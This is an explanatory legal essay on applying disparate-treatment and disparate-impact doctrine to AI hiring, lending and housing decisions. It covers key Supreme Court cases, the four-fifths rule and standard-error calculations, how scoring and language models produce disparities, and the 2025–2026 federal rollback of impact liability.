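# Disparate treatment and disparate impact as models for regulating AI decisions

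## The two legal standards and how AI systems make decisions

Disparate treatment and disparate impact are the two main legal theories of discrimination in the United States. Courts and regulators apply them to decisions about jobs, loans and housing, including those that AI systems now make or shape. For example, an employer might use an AI system to screen applicants for a warehouse supervisor job and reject a woman whose score falls below the cut-off. If she sues for disparate treatment, a court can ask whether she lost the job because she is a woman. If she sues for disparate impact, it can ask whether the system screens out women more often than men and, if so, whether the employer has a good enough reason for using it.

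The two standards can give different answers about the same system. A system that has no record of anyone's sex may still reject women at twice the rate of men. Another may lower an applicant's score because she is a woman, even though the overall results for men and women are equal. Sex is a protected characteristic, one of the traits, along with race, age, disability and others, that the law protects in particular kinds of decision. In this example, the employer is the deployer of the system, and the firm that built it is the developer.

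### Disparate treatment

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, forbids employers to refuse to hire people because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The usual definition of disparate treatment comes from a footnote in *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), where the Supreme Court described it as an employer who "simply treats some people less favorably than others" because of one of those characteristics. The Court added that proof of a discriminatory motive is critical, though a judge can sometimes infer it from the difference in treatment itself.

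The case concerned a trucking company. Black and Spanish-surnamed workers made up about 9% of its 6,472 employees but held only 13 of its 1,828 long-distance driving jobs, which paid better. Government witnesses described more than 40 specific incidents of discrimination. When a dockworker in Denver applied to drive long-distance, a personnel officer told him that he had one strike against him because he was a Chicano.

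The Supreme Court rejected the company's argument that statistics can never prove discrimination. Fair hiring ordinarily produces, over time, a workforce that roughly resembles the local population, so a large and lasting gap is often a sign of deliberate discrimination. The employer can rebut the figures, for instance by showing that the sample is small or that the comparison includes people who could not have done the job. Statistics therefore matter under both theories, as evidence of motive in a treatment case and as part of the wrong itself in an impact case. The evidence in the trucking case also included the personnel officer's remark, whereas an AI screening system usually generates plenty of numbers but no such remarks.

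### Disparate impact

Disparate impact, the other theory, is slightly older as Supreme Court doctrine. It dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a suit by 13 of the 14 Black employees at a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Until 1965 the company had openly confined Black workers to its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four departments that employed only whites. When it dropped that policy, it began to require a high school diploma for transfers out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work outside Labor. It later let existing employees without a diploma qualify for transfer by passing a general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have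 screened out about half of those graduates.

None of these rules mentioned race. But in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two tests. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court did not overturn that finding, and noted that the company even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to high school.

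The Court ruled against Duke Power anyway, without a dissent. It reasoned that Congress had directed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation", so an employer whose requirement excludes Black workers has to show that the requirement relates to the job. Duke Power could not show this, as it had done no meaningful study and a vice president testified only that the company thought the rules would improve the workforce in general. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule, and could not have met it, continued to do their jobs well and win promotions.

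Two parts of this reasoning carry over to AI. First, the Court traced the gap in scores to segregated schools, which Duke Power had not created, but it held the company responsible for sorting people by a measure that reproduced that inequality in its own jobs without a demonstrated business reason. Second, the Court said that Title VII does not require employers to prefer the less qualified and that they may use tests, provided that the tests "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract."

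In *Teamsters*, the Court described impact claims as challenges to practices that look neutral but hurt one group more than others, and that the employer cannot defend as necessary to its business. A plaintiff need not prove motive. The Court added that either theory may apply to a given set of facts, so the warehouse applicant could plead both.

### Where each theory applies

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection prohibits only purposeful discrimination. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the District of Columbia's police force challenged a written test of verbal skill that Black candidates failed about four times as often as white candidates. The Supreme Court held that a neutral rule does not deny equal protection simply because it burdens one race more than another, and that a challenger must trace the rule to a racially discriminatory purpose. The Court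 worried, among other things, that the opposite holding would cast doubt on a wide range of tax, welfare and licensing laws that weigh more heavily on poorer people and therefore on Black people. Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, the Court explained that knowing about a policy's effect on a group is not enough to show purpose. The official must have chosen the policy at least partly because of that effect, not merely in spite of it. So if a city learns that its benefits-screening software rejects more Black claimants than white ones, and keeps the software to save money, that alone does not violate the Equal Protection Clause.

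Whether a plaintiff can bring a disparate impact claim therefore depends on the statute. The Supreme Court gave a general test in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Texas non-profit argued that the state was placing too much subsidised housing in mostly Black city neighbourhoods and too little in white suburbs. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. Under its test, an antidiscrimination statute covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the mindset of the actor, and when that reading fits the statute's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race, and the majority read "otherwise make unavailable" as referring to results. Title VII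 similarly forbids classifying employees in ways that "otherwise adversely affect" their status.

Disparate-impact liability varies by law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, courts and agencies have also applied the theory to age discrimination in employment, to lending, and to disability discrimination in places open to the public. Congress expressly ruled it out for genetic discrimination. Private plaintiffs cannot bring impact suits under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal money. Applying the theory to lending is now contested. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no impact liability. A landlord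 could thus face an impact claim over an AI product that a federally funded school could use without facing one from private plaintiffs.

### The three steps of an impact claim

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the statute has set out the order of proof for these claims since then. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes that order for cases that reach summary judgment or trial. It is a Justice Department opinion and reflects the executive branch's current opposition to most disparate-impact liability.

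The plaintiff must first show that the employer uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact"; an imbalance in the workforce is not enough. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were mostly nonwhite and the staff in its other jobs mostly white. The Supreme Court sent the case back because no one had tied the gap to a specific hiring practice. The warehouse applicant might have to show, for example, that the screening score, rather than the advertising or the interviews, produced the shortfall of women. Congress relaxed this requirement in 1991. If the plaintiff can show that the elements of an employer's decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. That provision could be important where a model combines hundreds of inputs into one number.

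The employer must then prove that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Under *Wards Cove*, employers had only to produce some evidence of a justification, and plaintiffs had to disprove it. Congress reversed that part of the decision but did not define "job related" or "business necessity", and much of the argument over AI hiring tools is about how strict those requirements are.

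If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative practice that would meet the employer's need with a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. The Congressional Research Service illustrates all three steps with a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. The rule excludes far more women than men. The employer replies that workers must reach the top shelves, and the applicants suggest step stools. With a scoring model, the alternative might be a second model that predicts performance about as well and rejects fewer women.

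The Congressional Research Service notes that disparate impact cases are hard to win. They also pay less under Title VII, because a plaintiff can recover damages only by proving disparate treatment.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU directives and the UK's Equality Act 2010 draw a similar distinction but call the two categories direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating a person less favourably than another because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies it can justify it. Justification requires a legitimate aim and appropriate and necessary means under EU law, and a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim under the British statute.

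Direct and indirect discrimination correspond closely, but not exactly, to the American concepts of disparate treatment and disparate impact. Direct discrimination does not require a conscious motive, hostile or otherwise. An employer who keeps women off the night shift out of concern for their safety treats them less favourably because of their sex, and his good intentions are not a defence. He generally cannot argue that the policy's benefits outweighed its harms either, because European and British law do not allow a justification for direct discrimination outside specific exceptions, of which age is the main one. The line between direct and indirect discrimination therefore matters more for an AI system, which has no motives in the ordinary sense, than it might for a human manager. European legislators also wrote indirect discrimination into the legislation, so courts there do not need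 the *Inclusive Communities* test.

### Measuring a disparity: the four-fifths rule

US agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (80%) of the rate for the group with the highest rate. This rule of thumb comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978.

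Suppose that 1,000 men (group A) and 500 women (group B) apply to the warehouse company, and that the screening system passes 300 of the men and 90 of the women.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Group B | 500 | 90 | 18% |

The ratio is 18 / 30 = 0.60, below the 0.80 threshold. With the men's rate unchanged, the system would have had to select at least 120 women to meet that threshold.

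A ratio takes no account of luck, so statisticians also compare the gap with its standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce if both groups had the same prospects. Overall the system selected 390 of 1,500 people, or 26%. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is then

√(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The observed gap is 12 points, about five standard errors, and chance would produce one that large less than once in a million tries. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case on jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that a difference beyond two or three standard deviations is enough to make random selection a suspect explanation.

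The two measures can disagree. With a tenth as many applicants (30 of 100 men, 9 of 50 women), the ratio is still 0.60, but the gap shrinks to about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. If a platform instead screens 100,000 men and 50,000 women and passes 30% of the men and 27% of the women, the ratio is 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. Yet the gap is about twelve standard errors, and 1,500 more women would have passed at the men's rate. AI systems often work at this scale, so the ratio alone is a poor way to assess them.

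In the warehouse company's case, the figures are good evidence for the first step of a disparate impact claim, once the plaintiff ties them to the screening score. They do not explain the gap. The men who applied may have had more supervisory experience, or the score may penalise something irrelevant to the job. The figures also do not establish that this particular woman would have got an interview under a better system, or that anyone meant to keep women out.

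The Guidelines may soon be rescinded. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged that they were still in effect but declared them unconstitutional. In July the EEOC listed rescinding them among its plans and projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. That change took effect on July 31 and has limited practical consequences for private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

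Rescission would remove the agencies' rule of thumb and their instructions for proving that a test is job related, but it would not change the statute. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring impact claims under Title VII, the National Law Review points out, and courts might still treat the old validation methods as persuasive.

### How a scoring model and a language model decide

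A scoring model turns a file into a number. To build one for hiring, a developer gathers records of past workers. Each record holds inputs, such as years of experience or length of the last job, and a label, the outcome to predict, such as whether the person was still employed after a year. In a simple version the model is a weighted sum squeezed into a probability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)),

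where each x is an input, each w its weight, and b a constant. Training is a search for the weights that bring the scores as close as possible to the recorded labels, taken over all the records together. A new applicant's details then go into the formula, and the deployer invites everyone above a cut-off. Many commercial systems replace the sum with hundreds of small decision trees or a neural network, which makes the influence of any one input harder to read, but the procedure is the same. People choose the label, the records, the inputs and the cut-off. The weights come out of a calculation, and nobody need ever have looked at them.

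To have a language model assess an applicant, the deployer gives it a job description, the applicant's résumé and an instruction, such as to rate the candidate from 1 to 10. The model breaks this text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The rating is one of the tokens it produces. Many models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, which becomes part of the text from which they compute the answer. Because the choice of tokens can involve chance, the same résumé may get a 7 on one run and a 6 on another.

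A language model differs from a scoring model in two ways that matter for discrimination law. First, a scoring model has a definite list of inputs, so one can check whether sex is on it, while a language model receives whatever the résumé contains, including a first name, a women's college or a gap for maternity leave. Second, a language model's weights usually come from training on a very large body of general text, followed by further training on examples and ratings of good answers, rather than from the employer's own records. An employer can therefore use the model to rank applicants without ever defining a good employee in measurable terms.

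### How disparities arise without anyone wanting them

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), gave lawyers the standard account of how a model can disadvantage a group even when its developers don't intend it to. Much of the disadvantage comes from the choice of what to predict. No database records who is a "good employee", so the developer has to pick a stand-in, such as sales, supervisors' ratings or time in the job. Each would rank the same applicants differently, and if women leave warehouse jobs sooner because the shifts clash with school hours, a model that predicts time in the job will favour men. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented a large-scale case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). US health systems were using a model to find patients who needed extra care, and its developers had trained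 it to predict medical costs. It predicted costs well, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients flagged for extra help from about 18% to 47%.

Past decisions are a convenient label for training a model, because every employer has them. A model trained on them learns to imitate the people who made them. St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to reproduce the choices of its admissions panel, partly to make them more consistent. The program agreed with the panel more than nine times in ten. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found that it had been marking down women and applicants with non-European names, much as the panel had. Even outcomes that look objective can depend on past decisions.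 A lender has repayment records only for the people it lent to, and an employer has performance records only for the people it hired.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that developers design hiring tools on data that do not sufficiently reflect all workers, and that the tools can shut out qualified people as a result. This happens partly because training minimises total error, so a group that supplies 2% of the records has little effect on the model's weights, and the model will mostly apply to it the patterns that hold for everyone else. Estimates for a small group are also less certain. Uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so an average from 100 records is about ten times as uncertain as one from 10,000. The errors may not all disadvantage the smaller group,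 but if the model cannot tell the group's strong candidates from its weak ones, their scores cluster around the middle and the strong candidates miss a high cut-off.

Correlated inputs are the hardest source to remove. Banks and colleagues describe a lender whose model predicts default without using race. The model links higher default rates to shopping at certain stores, using certain banks or living in certain census tracts. All of these are correlated with race because of segregation, unequal inherited wealth and unequal access to ordinary credit, so the model turns down more Black applicants even though it works as the lender intended. Some of these inputs may be proxies, neutral factors that stand in for a protected characteristic, but which ones qualify is disputed.

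A single input can create a disparity between groups. Suppose the warehouse company's model does not use sex but scores anyone with a two-year employment gap below the cut-off, and that such gaps appear in 30% of women's files and 10% of men's. If the model rejects no one else, 70% of the women and 90% of the men pass, a ratio of 0.78. Removing the gap from the inputs may not help much, since age at first promotion and number of past employers carry some of the same information. With a language model, there may be no separate input to remove, because the dates on the résumé show the gap.

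## The case for forbidding only decisions made on protected grounds

The narrowest way to regulate AI decisions is to forbid only disparate treatment, which means rejecting someone because of sex, race, age or another protected characteristic. Under this approach, unequal results may be evidence of discrimination but are not discrimination in themselves. The US executive branch adopted this position as policy in 2025, and the Justice Department set out a legal basis for much of it in two opinions in June 2026.

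### The argument from reasons

In ordinary speech, to discriminate against someone is to treat her worse for a particular kind of reason. On this view, a landlord discriminates if he turns away a tenant for being Black, but not if he turns away everyone with a recent eviction, even if more of his Black applicants have one. A white applicant with the same record would also be turned away. The Office of Legal Counsel, in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), also objects that impact liability can be unfair to the decider, because it can make him answer for "differences that never mattered to him", including some he did not know about.

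The fairness argument is strongest when the decision-maker did not help create the difference between groups. A lender that refuses applicants with low savings did not cause the gap in inherited wealth between its Black and white applicants. Governments can address that gap through schools, taxes or housing policy, and a person can support all of these and still deny that the lender has discriminated.

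Under a rule about reasons, a developer also knows in advance what to leave out. Before it has any customers, the developer of a scoring model can keep race, sex and age off the list of inputs and forbid its staff to pick any other input as a substitute for them. Disparate impact, however, depends on who applies. Suppose a model passes everyone with at least three years' experience. At one warehouse, 45% of the women and 50% of the men who apply have that much, a ratio of 0.90. At another, the figures are 30% and 50%, a ratio of 0.60. Only the second employer falls short of the four-fifths rule, although both use the same model.

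Chance adds to the uncertainty. If a developer makes ten independent comparisons between groups and applies the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a system with no real disparity will produce at least one "significant" gap about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Checking for disparities also costs money. The Office of Legal Counsel cites a declaration that one regulator's reading of one statute can add more than $1 million a year to a company's compliance costs. The declaration comes from a lawsuit the US Chamber of Commerce brought to overturn that reading, so the figure is not a neutral estimate.

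Leaving out information about protected traits is harder with a language model, which receives the whole résumé. An employer can tell the model to ignore sex but cannot easily confirm that the instruction worked.

### Discrimination as disrespect

In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), the philosopher and legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson gives a moral basis for focusing on the reasons behind a decision. He argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows a failure to respect someone as a person. In his account, respect partly means giving a person's interests the same weight as anyone else's. A manager fails to do this if he cares less when a Black applicant misses out on a job than when a white applicant does. Respect also means treating people as individuals who shape their own lives, so a manager should not ignore the evidence of what a woman has done with her life and rely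 on a generalisation about women instead.

This account explains why the reason for a decision could matter apart from the harm. An applicant loses the same wages whether the employer rejects her for being a woman or for lacking a forklift licence, but only the first decision treats her as worth less. The account also separates disrespect from other objections to an unequal result. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), Eidelson accepts that a model can do social damage by accurately sorting people on qualities that past injustice has distributed unevenly. This objection is to the society the model helps to produce, and it can hold even if nobody has disrespected a particular applicant.

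The law forbids some decisions that show no disrespect and permits some that do. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a city agency required female employees to pay about 15% more into the pension fund than male employees because women on average live longer. The generalisation was true and the policy showed no obvious contempt for women, but the Supreme Court held that it violated Title VII. A ban on using protected characteristics therefore needs some justification beyond disrespect, such as the value of a rule that decision-makers may not break even for sensible reasons.

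Conduct can also be disrespectful even when an intent rule would not forbid it. Suppose a lender learns that its model makes far more mistakes about Black applicants and keeps it because no one at the firm cares about their losses. Such indifference can itself be disrespectful on Eidelson's account. It would probably not count as a discriminatory purpose under the constitutional test from *Feeney*, since the lender kept the model in spite of the harm, not because of it.

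### The opinion on credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors from discriminating against applicants "on the basis of" characteristics that now include race, sex and age. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the agencies that enforce the Act, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether it covers disparate impact. On June 12, 2026, the Office answered that it does not.

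Dictionaries define discriminating against a person as distinguishing him unfavourably from others, and the Office infers that a creditor ordinarily has to be aware of a difference to do this. The Office also argues from causation. The Supreme Court has read phrases such as "because of" to require a but-for cause, a factor without which the decision would have been different. The Office reasons that if a creditor takes no account of race, the decision would have been the same for an applicant of another race, so race did not cause it.

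The reasoning suits a human loan officer, who usually knows what he is taking into account. But suppose a developer leaves sex among a model's hundreds of inputs, and training gives it a large negative weight. Changing an applicant's sex will then change her score, although no person decided to hold it against her. Her sex is a but-for cause of the result without being what the Office calls a "conscious factor" in the creditor's decision. The Office does not consider such a case, and neither of its June opinions mentions algorithms or AI. The nearest passage concerns an exception in the credit statute that lets lenders use age in an "empirically derived credit system", a statistical method of scoring applicants, as long as they do not count an elderly applicant's age against her.

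The Office next applies the *Inclusive Communities* test and finds that the credit statute lacks phrases about results like those in Title VII and the Fair Housing Act. It quotes Winnie Taylor, whom it counts among the advocates of disparate impact liability in lending, as conceding in 2018 that the Supreme Court's textual analysis does not support such claims.

One holding in *Inclusive Communities* supports the opposite conclusion. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act's separate section on mortgages and similar transactions covers disparate impact, even though it forbids discrimination "because of" race and, like the credit statute, has no phrase about results. The Office replies that this section took its meaning from the adjacent section on sales and rentals, and that the credit statute has no comparable section. This is a plausible reading of a brief passage, but it means that the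 words "discriminate" and "because of" do not settle the matter alone. A mortgage applicant can still bring an impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, whereas an applicant for a car loan has to rely on the credit statute.

The opposing case relies largely on the Act's history. In 1976, when Congress extended the Act from sex and marital status to race and other characteristics, committees in both houses wrote that *Griggs* should guide its application. In 1977, the Federal Reserve Board added this "effects test" to Regulation B, which implements the Act. The Office gives the committee reports little weight, partly because Congress did not vote on them and partly because, in its view, the 1976 law only added groups to a prohibition dating from 1974. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the current Regulation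 B, describes the 1976 law as a re-enactment. This matters because a committee's explanation of a law that Congress is about to pass is better evidence of the law's meaning than a comment on one it has already passed.

The Alliance also points to failed bills from 1995 and 1997 that would have limited liability to intentional discrimination. The Office counters that no federal appeals court had squarely held that the Act covers disparate impact, so Congress had no settled interpretation to endorse when it amended the Act in 2010. The Office's view has changed since 2018, when it advised informally that the Act could reasonably cover disparate impact. At that time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and the Office now looks for the single best reading.

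### The opinion on Title VII

Title VII is a harder case for this position because Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026 therefore accepts that the liability exists. Citing *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) and *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it argues instead that the EEOC's reading of the liability is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to make decisions by race. When one reading of a statute raises serious constitutional doubts, lawyers look for another that the text allows, and the Office offers one that treats disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent. An employer would be liable only if the circumstances supported a strong inference of deliberate discrimination, but the plaintiff would not have to prove what any manager was thinking.

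*Griggs* is a difficulty for this view, because Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office answers that the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests at least suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination.

The Office derives three corrections to the order of proof from this reading. The one that would help employers most concerns business necessity. An employer would need to show only that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that ordinary selection methods relate to the job. The Office's examples include aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements. Duke Power lost its case over methods of this kind, a diploma requirement and two aptitude tests.

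The second correction is a stricter standard of causation. From the complaint onward, the plaintiff would have to tie the disparity to a specific practice rather than to outside factors or the employer's other practices. The Office does not discuss the 1991 provision that lets a court treat a process as one practice when its parts cannot be separated.

Finally, the plaintiff would have to identify an alternative that has a smaller disparity and serves the employer equally well, including on cost. The Office reasons that an employer who refuses such an alternative probably wants the disparity, since it lacks the innocent explanation that the alternative was worse. The employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

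Under these corrections, the woman whom the warehouse company's system rejected would probably lose. The Uniform Guidelines would require the company to show with a validation study that its score relates to the work. The Office counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for such a study, depending on its type. Under the Office's reading, the company would only need to explain why the score is a sensible way to look for reliable supervisors. She would then need to find another model that predicts as well, costs no more and rejects fewer women, and the company could win by showing that there was room for reasonable doubt. The result might be different if her complaint were about age. The Office expressly leaves age discrimination law aside because age classifications are less suspect than racial ones under the Constitution.

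On July 1 a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that Title VII has never dealt only with motive, because its original text forbade practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They note that the idea of impact as a tool for exposing intent comes from Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and that *Callais* concerned congressional districting. They also say the Office offers no evidence that impact liability drives employers to decide by race, and that its presumption of job-relatedness contradicts the statute.

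The text of the 1991 law supports the former officials. Its rule on damages distinguishes "unlawful intentional discrimination" from a practice "that is unlawful because of its disparate impact". Congress evidently treated these as different wrongs, which is hard to reconcile with the view that disparate impact is only a means of proving intentional discrimination. The Office's reading therefore depends heavily on its constitutional argument. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says the opinion binds only the EEOC, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* points out that it cannot protect employers from private suits or state enforcement.

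### What the position has changed

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order's main practical argument is that employers who fear disparate-impact lawsuits avoid genuine tests of skill and cannot hire on merit.

That September the EEOC told its staff to close workers' pending complaints if they rested only on disparate impact. In June 2026 it issued an enforcement plan that gives priority to intentional discrimination, National Law Review reports. Workers can still sue on their own, but without the help of an agency that can demand an employer's records before a lawsuit. That help matters especially with AI screening, because a rejected applicant seldom knows how many other people the system rejected or who they were.

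The change has gone furthest in federally funded programmes. Private plaintiffs have been unable to bring disparate impact claims under Title VI since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), which left enforcement to the agencies that provide the funding. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced the same step in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). If a school district's software wrongly flags Black pupils for discipline more often than white pupils, neither the pupils nor the Education Department can now challenge it under Title VI based on the disparity alone.

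In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from Regulation B. Its new rule, in force since July 2026, also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. In August the FTC also abandoned disparate impact cases, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported.

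Two lawsuits challenge the credit rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed *NFHA v. CFPB* in Washington, D.C., in May. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the other in Massachusetts in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The Alliance argues that the rule contradicts the statute, that the CFPB failed to weigh the evidence, and that the agency's acting director, Russell Vought, lacked the authority to issue the rule. A court could therefore strike down the rule without deciding whether the credit statute covers disparate impact.

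Housing law has changed less. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to delete its disparate impact regulations and leave the subject to the courts. In August HUD (2026) reopened that proposal for comment and added a second to remove disparate impact from its Title VI rules. Neither was final at that point. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities*, and even a final rule would not end them.

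Texas adopted this position in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. The Act forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, and provides that a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate." Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. But the Act covers developers directly, whereas Title VII mainly covers employers, and it lets the attorney general demand information about a system's purpose, training data and inputs. Other states keep impact liability in their own laws. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general have said they will continue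 to enforce civil rights protections.

### A coded cut-off and a deliberate proxy

An intent rule applies most easily to a system that carries out a discriminatory instruction. The company iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, filed in 2022, the EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that more than 200 qualified applicants had been rejected as a result. One rejected applicant applied again, changing only her date of birth to a later one, and was offered an interview. Her two applications amounted to a paired test, which compares two files that differ only in a signal of a protected characteristic. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000.

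Intent in this sense does not require hostility. Even if iTutorGroup had used an age cut-off because it believed its customers preferred younger tutors, that would still have been disparate treatment. But the case is a limited guide to AI because, according to the EEOC, a person chose the ages and the software only applied them.

Suppose the company had instead rejected everyone who finished college before 1987, choosing that year to keep out older tutors. The software would then have had no record of anyone's age. The Office of Legal Counsel says in the fourth footnote of its credit opinion that a creditor discriminates intentionally if he picks a neutral characteristic because he believes it will correlate with a protected one. The new Regulation B similarly keeps liability for proxies that lenders design or apply "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on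 protected characteristics."

Liability for disparate treatment depends on why someone wrote a rule, so the same line of code can be lawful or unlawful. Knowing that the rule correlates with a protected trait is not enough. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an employer who fires a worker to stop him from qualifying for a pension does not necessarily discriminate by age, even though long-serving employees tend to be older. Likewise, if the tutoring company had rejected earlier graduates because it thought recent degrees taught better methods, it would not have been liable for disparate treatment, even if it knew that older applicants would lose out.

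It is difficult to prove that a decision was made on protected grounds. A plaintiff might find an email or a design document that gives the true reason, but a careful developer can avoid writing one. A developer who wants to exclude a group can choose training data or inputs that have that effect, and the resulting model may look just like one built in good faith. Barocas and Selbst call this problem masking.

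### A model that never sees race

Often no one chooses a model's inputs one by one. In the example from Banks and colleagues, training led a lender's model to rely on where people shop, bank and live. Suppose this lender refuses Black applicants at twice the rate of white ones. Nobody picked these inputs to stand in for race, and a white applicant with the same file would get the same score. Under the credit opinion, the new Regulation B and the Texas statute, the lender has not discriminated.

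The main objection to an intent rule is that it does not cover this system. The National Fair Housing Alliance warns that without impact liability, lenders' models can "bake in" earlier discrimination. The former EEOC officials call impact protections "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers. If disparities increasingly come from training rather than anyone's choice, a law that forbids only intentional discrimination will cover a shrinking share of them.

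Defenders of the rule can answer that the lender did nothing wrong. It refused these applicants because they seemed likely to default, which is what lenders are supposed to consider. Making it liable would hold it responsible for the effects of segregation, and might encourage it to weigh applicants' race to even out the results. This answer is fairly persuasive when the model's predictions about the applicants are right. It is much less persuasive when the model overestimates their risk, for instance because the training records included few borrowers like them. Those applicants lose a loan for no good reason, and an intent rule gives them no claim. The lender also loses when it turns away good customers, so it has some incentive to find the mistake, but a weak one if the group is a small part of its business.

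A second reply is that the disparity can still help prove intent, as the Office of Legal Counsel says in both opinions. An unexplained input that excludes mainly Black applicants would look suspicious. But the inference is weaker for a trained model than for a rule that a manager wrote. Duke Power had to explain why it wanted diplomas, whereas a lender can say, usually truthfully, that the training program selected the input because it improved the predictions. The Supreme Court is also due to review the role of disparate impact evidence in a dispute over school admissions, and may change how much such evidence counts. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the ruling could affect employment cases.

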